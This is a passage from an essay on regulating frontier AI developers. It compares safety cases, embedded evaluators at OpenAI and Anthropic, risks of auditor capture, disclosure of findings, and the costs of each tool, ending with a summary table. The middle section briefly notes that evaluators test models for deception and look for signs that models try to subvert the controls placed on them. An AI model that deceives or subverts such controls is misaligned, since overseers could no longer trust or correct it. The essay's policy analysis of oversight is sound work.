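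The main objection is that somebody must still judge the argument, and a poor safety case can look finished. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft, with an outside company, QinetiQ, as adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified without making this plain to its customer, and that QinetiQ had raised no effective objection. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", and blamed it partly on a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

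A developer that has released several harmless models may make the same assumption, and an unmotivated reader of its safety case may not notice. thezvi doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

Even so, putting the burden of proof on the developer helps a regulator that can judge only some of the argument. If it can't tell whether the 40 tasks represent a real attack, it can refuse approval and ask for better evidence without having to prove that they don't. The regulator might refuse nearly everything, since Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions involved, or it might approve nearly everything under political pressure.

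### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the developer's office can see how much effort goes into the tests and doesn't have to reconstruct it from logs. At the hypothetical developer, they would have seen one engineer run the hacking tasks and then leave.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law, along with risk assessments and outside testing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators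 voluntarily. Amodei also proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and a government power to block training or release, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that much of the danger arises before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also won't reveal risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

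OpenAI signed up four outside groups in mid-November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's job comes closest to judging evaluation quality. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will provide resources such as unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each group needs.

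The terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). thezvi writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

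Apollo Research negotiated a useful protection, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also state how any removal affects its conclusions, so readers can at least know that something is missing.

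Banking is a less reassuring precedent than Amodei suggests. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The New York Times reported that roughly 110 government examiners were working inside the bank at the time, but none in the unit's offices. Placing examiners inside a company doesn't help if they are in the wrong department, and the company usually knows better than they do where they should be.

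Capture is the other danger. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess, depend on them for information and may want a job at the company later will tend to see things the company's way, even without bribes. Many of the people who can do this work also already know each other. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, alleges that Amodei's scheme would put Anthropic's associates in charge of auditing every rival. It offers little evidence that evaluators would obey Anthropic, but it is right that a company shouldn't choose the people who inspect its competitors. The remedies for auditors, assignment by the regulator and pay from a common levy, would work here too, and the regulator could also rotate evaluators every year or two.

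Publishing evaluators' findings also matters, because if they stay private, the public will have to trust the evaluators as well as the company. After Siemens pleaded guilty to foreign bribery in 2008, two monitors got sweeping access to its records and staff for four years. When journalists asked for the monitors' reports, the US Justice Department opposed release, arguing in part that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective compliance program, as Garrett and Mitchell recount. The judge agreed that much of the material was exempt from disclosure.

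### What each tool reaches and what it costs

Companies often object to evaluation mandates because of the price of audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, cites a business group's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. It also cites a reply that this is modest next to the cost of developing AI, which is surely true for the largest developers. For smaller ones, the report relays several ways to reduce the cost, such as letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without collecting all of it.

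For careful developers, delay and mistaken suspicion cost more than paperwork. Under the rule that clears a model only if the remaining chance of danger is below 5%, a developer whose test has a sensitivity of 0.85 has to wait because a 6% chance remains, even though its model is probably harmless. If the danger would do $5 billion of damage, waiting is worthwhile because the expected damage of $300 million exceeds the $100 million cost of delay. If it would do $1 billion, the expected damage is only $60 million, and the rule costs more than it saves. A regulator can reduce this burden by setting a stricter bar for catastrophic harms than for ordinary ones, and by deciding quickly.

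The table assumes that somebody enforces each tool competently.

| Tool | Authenticity | Effort | Inference | Cost, and burden on careful developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required records and inspection | Strong, if the record covers every run | Shows tries, tokens and setups, but not whether they were sensible | Weak | Storage and inspectors; little extra for a developer that already keeps good logs |
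| Unannounced re-testing | Strong for the model on sale | Only if the re-testers try harder | Good for safeguards, weak for dangerous abilities | Cheap per test; disputes when scores differ by chance |
| Comparing forecasts with outcomes | Some | Good where others can later retry failed tasks | Good for frequent harms, almost none for catastrophes | Years of data; honest forecasters sometimes look bad through luck |
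| Penalties for false statements | Strong | Only for specific statements | Weak | Low; lawyers will make reports vaguer unless the law sets the questions |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Strong | Strong, if a colleague saw the work | Some, when staff privately disagreed with the conclusion | Some weak complaints and strained trust among staff |
| Negligence suits | Some, through the exchange of evidence | Good against very poor work, after the harm | Some, with expert witnesses | High legal costs; thorough records can become evidence against the company |
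| Safety cases, with the burden on the developer | Some, if reviewers can see the logs | Good, because weak evidence doesn't earn approval | Strongest of the tools, if reviewers are able and independent | Delays for harmless models; skilled reviewers are scarce |
| Evaluators inside the company | Strong | Strongest of the tools, with employee-like access | Good, if they may publish disagreements | Several million dollars a year for a full-time team; possible leaks and capture |
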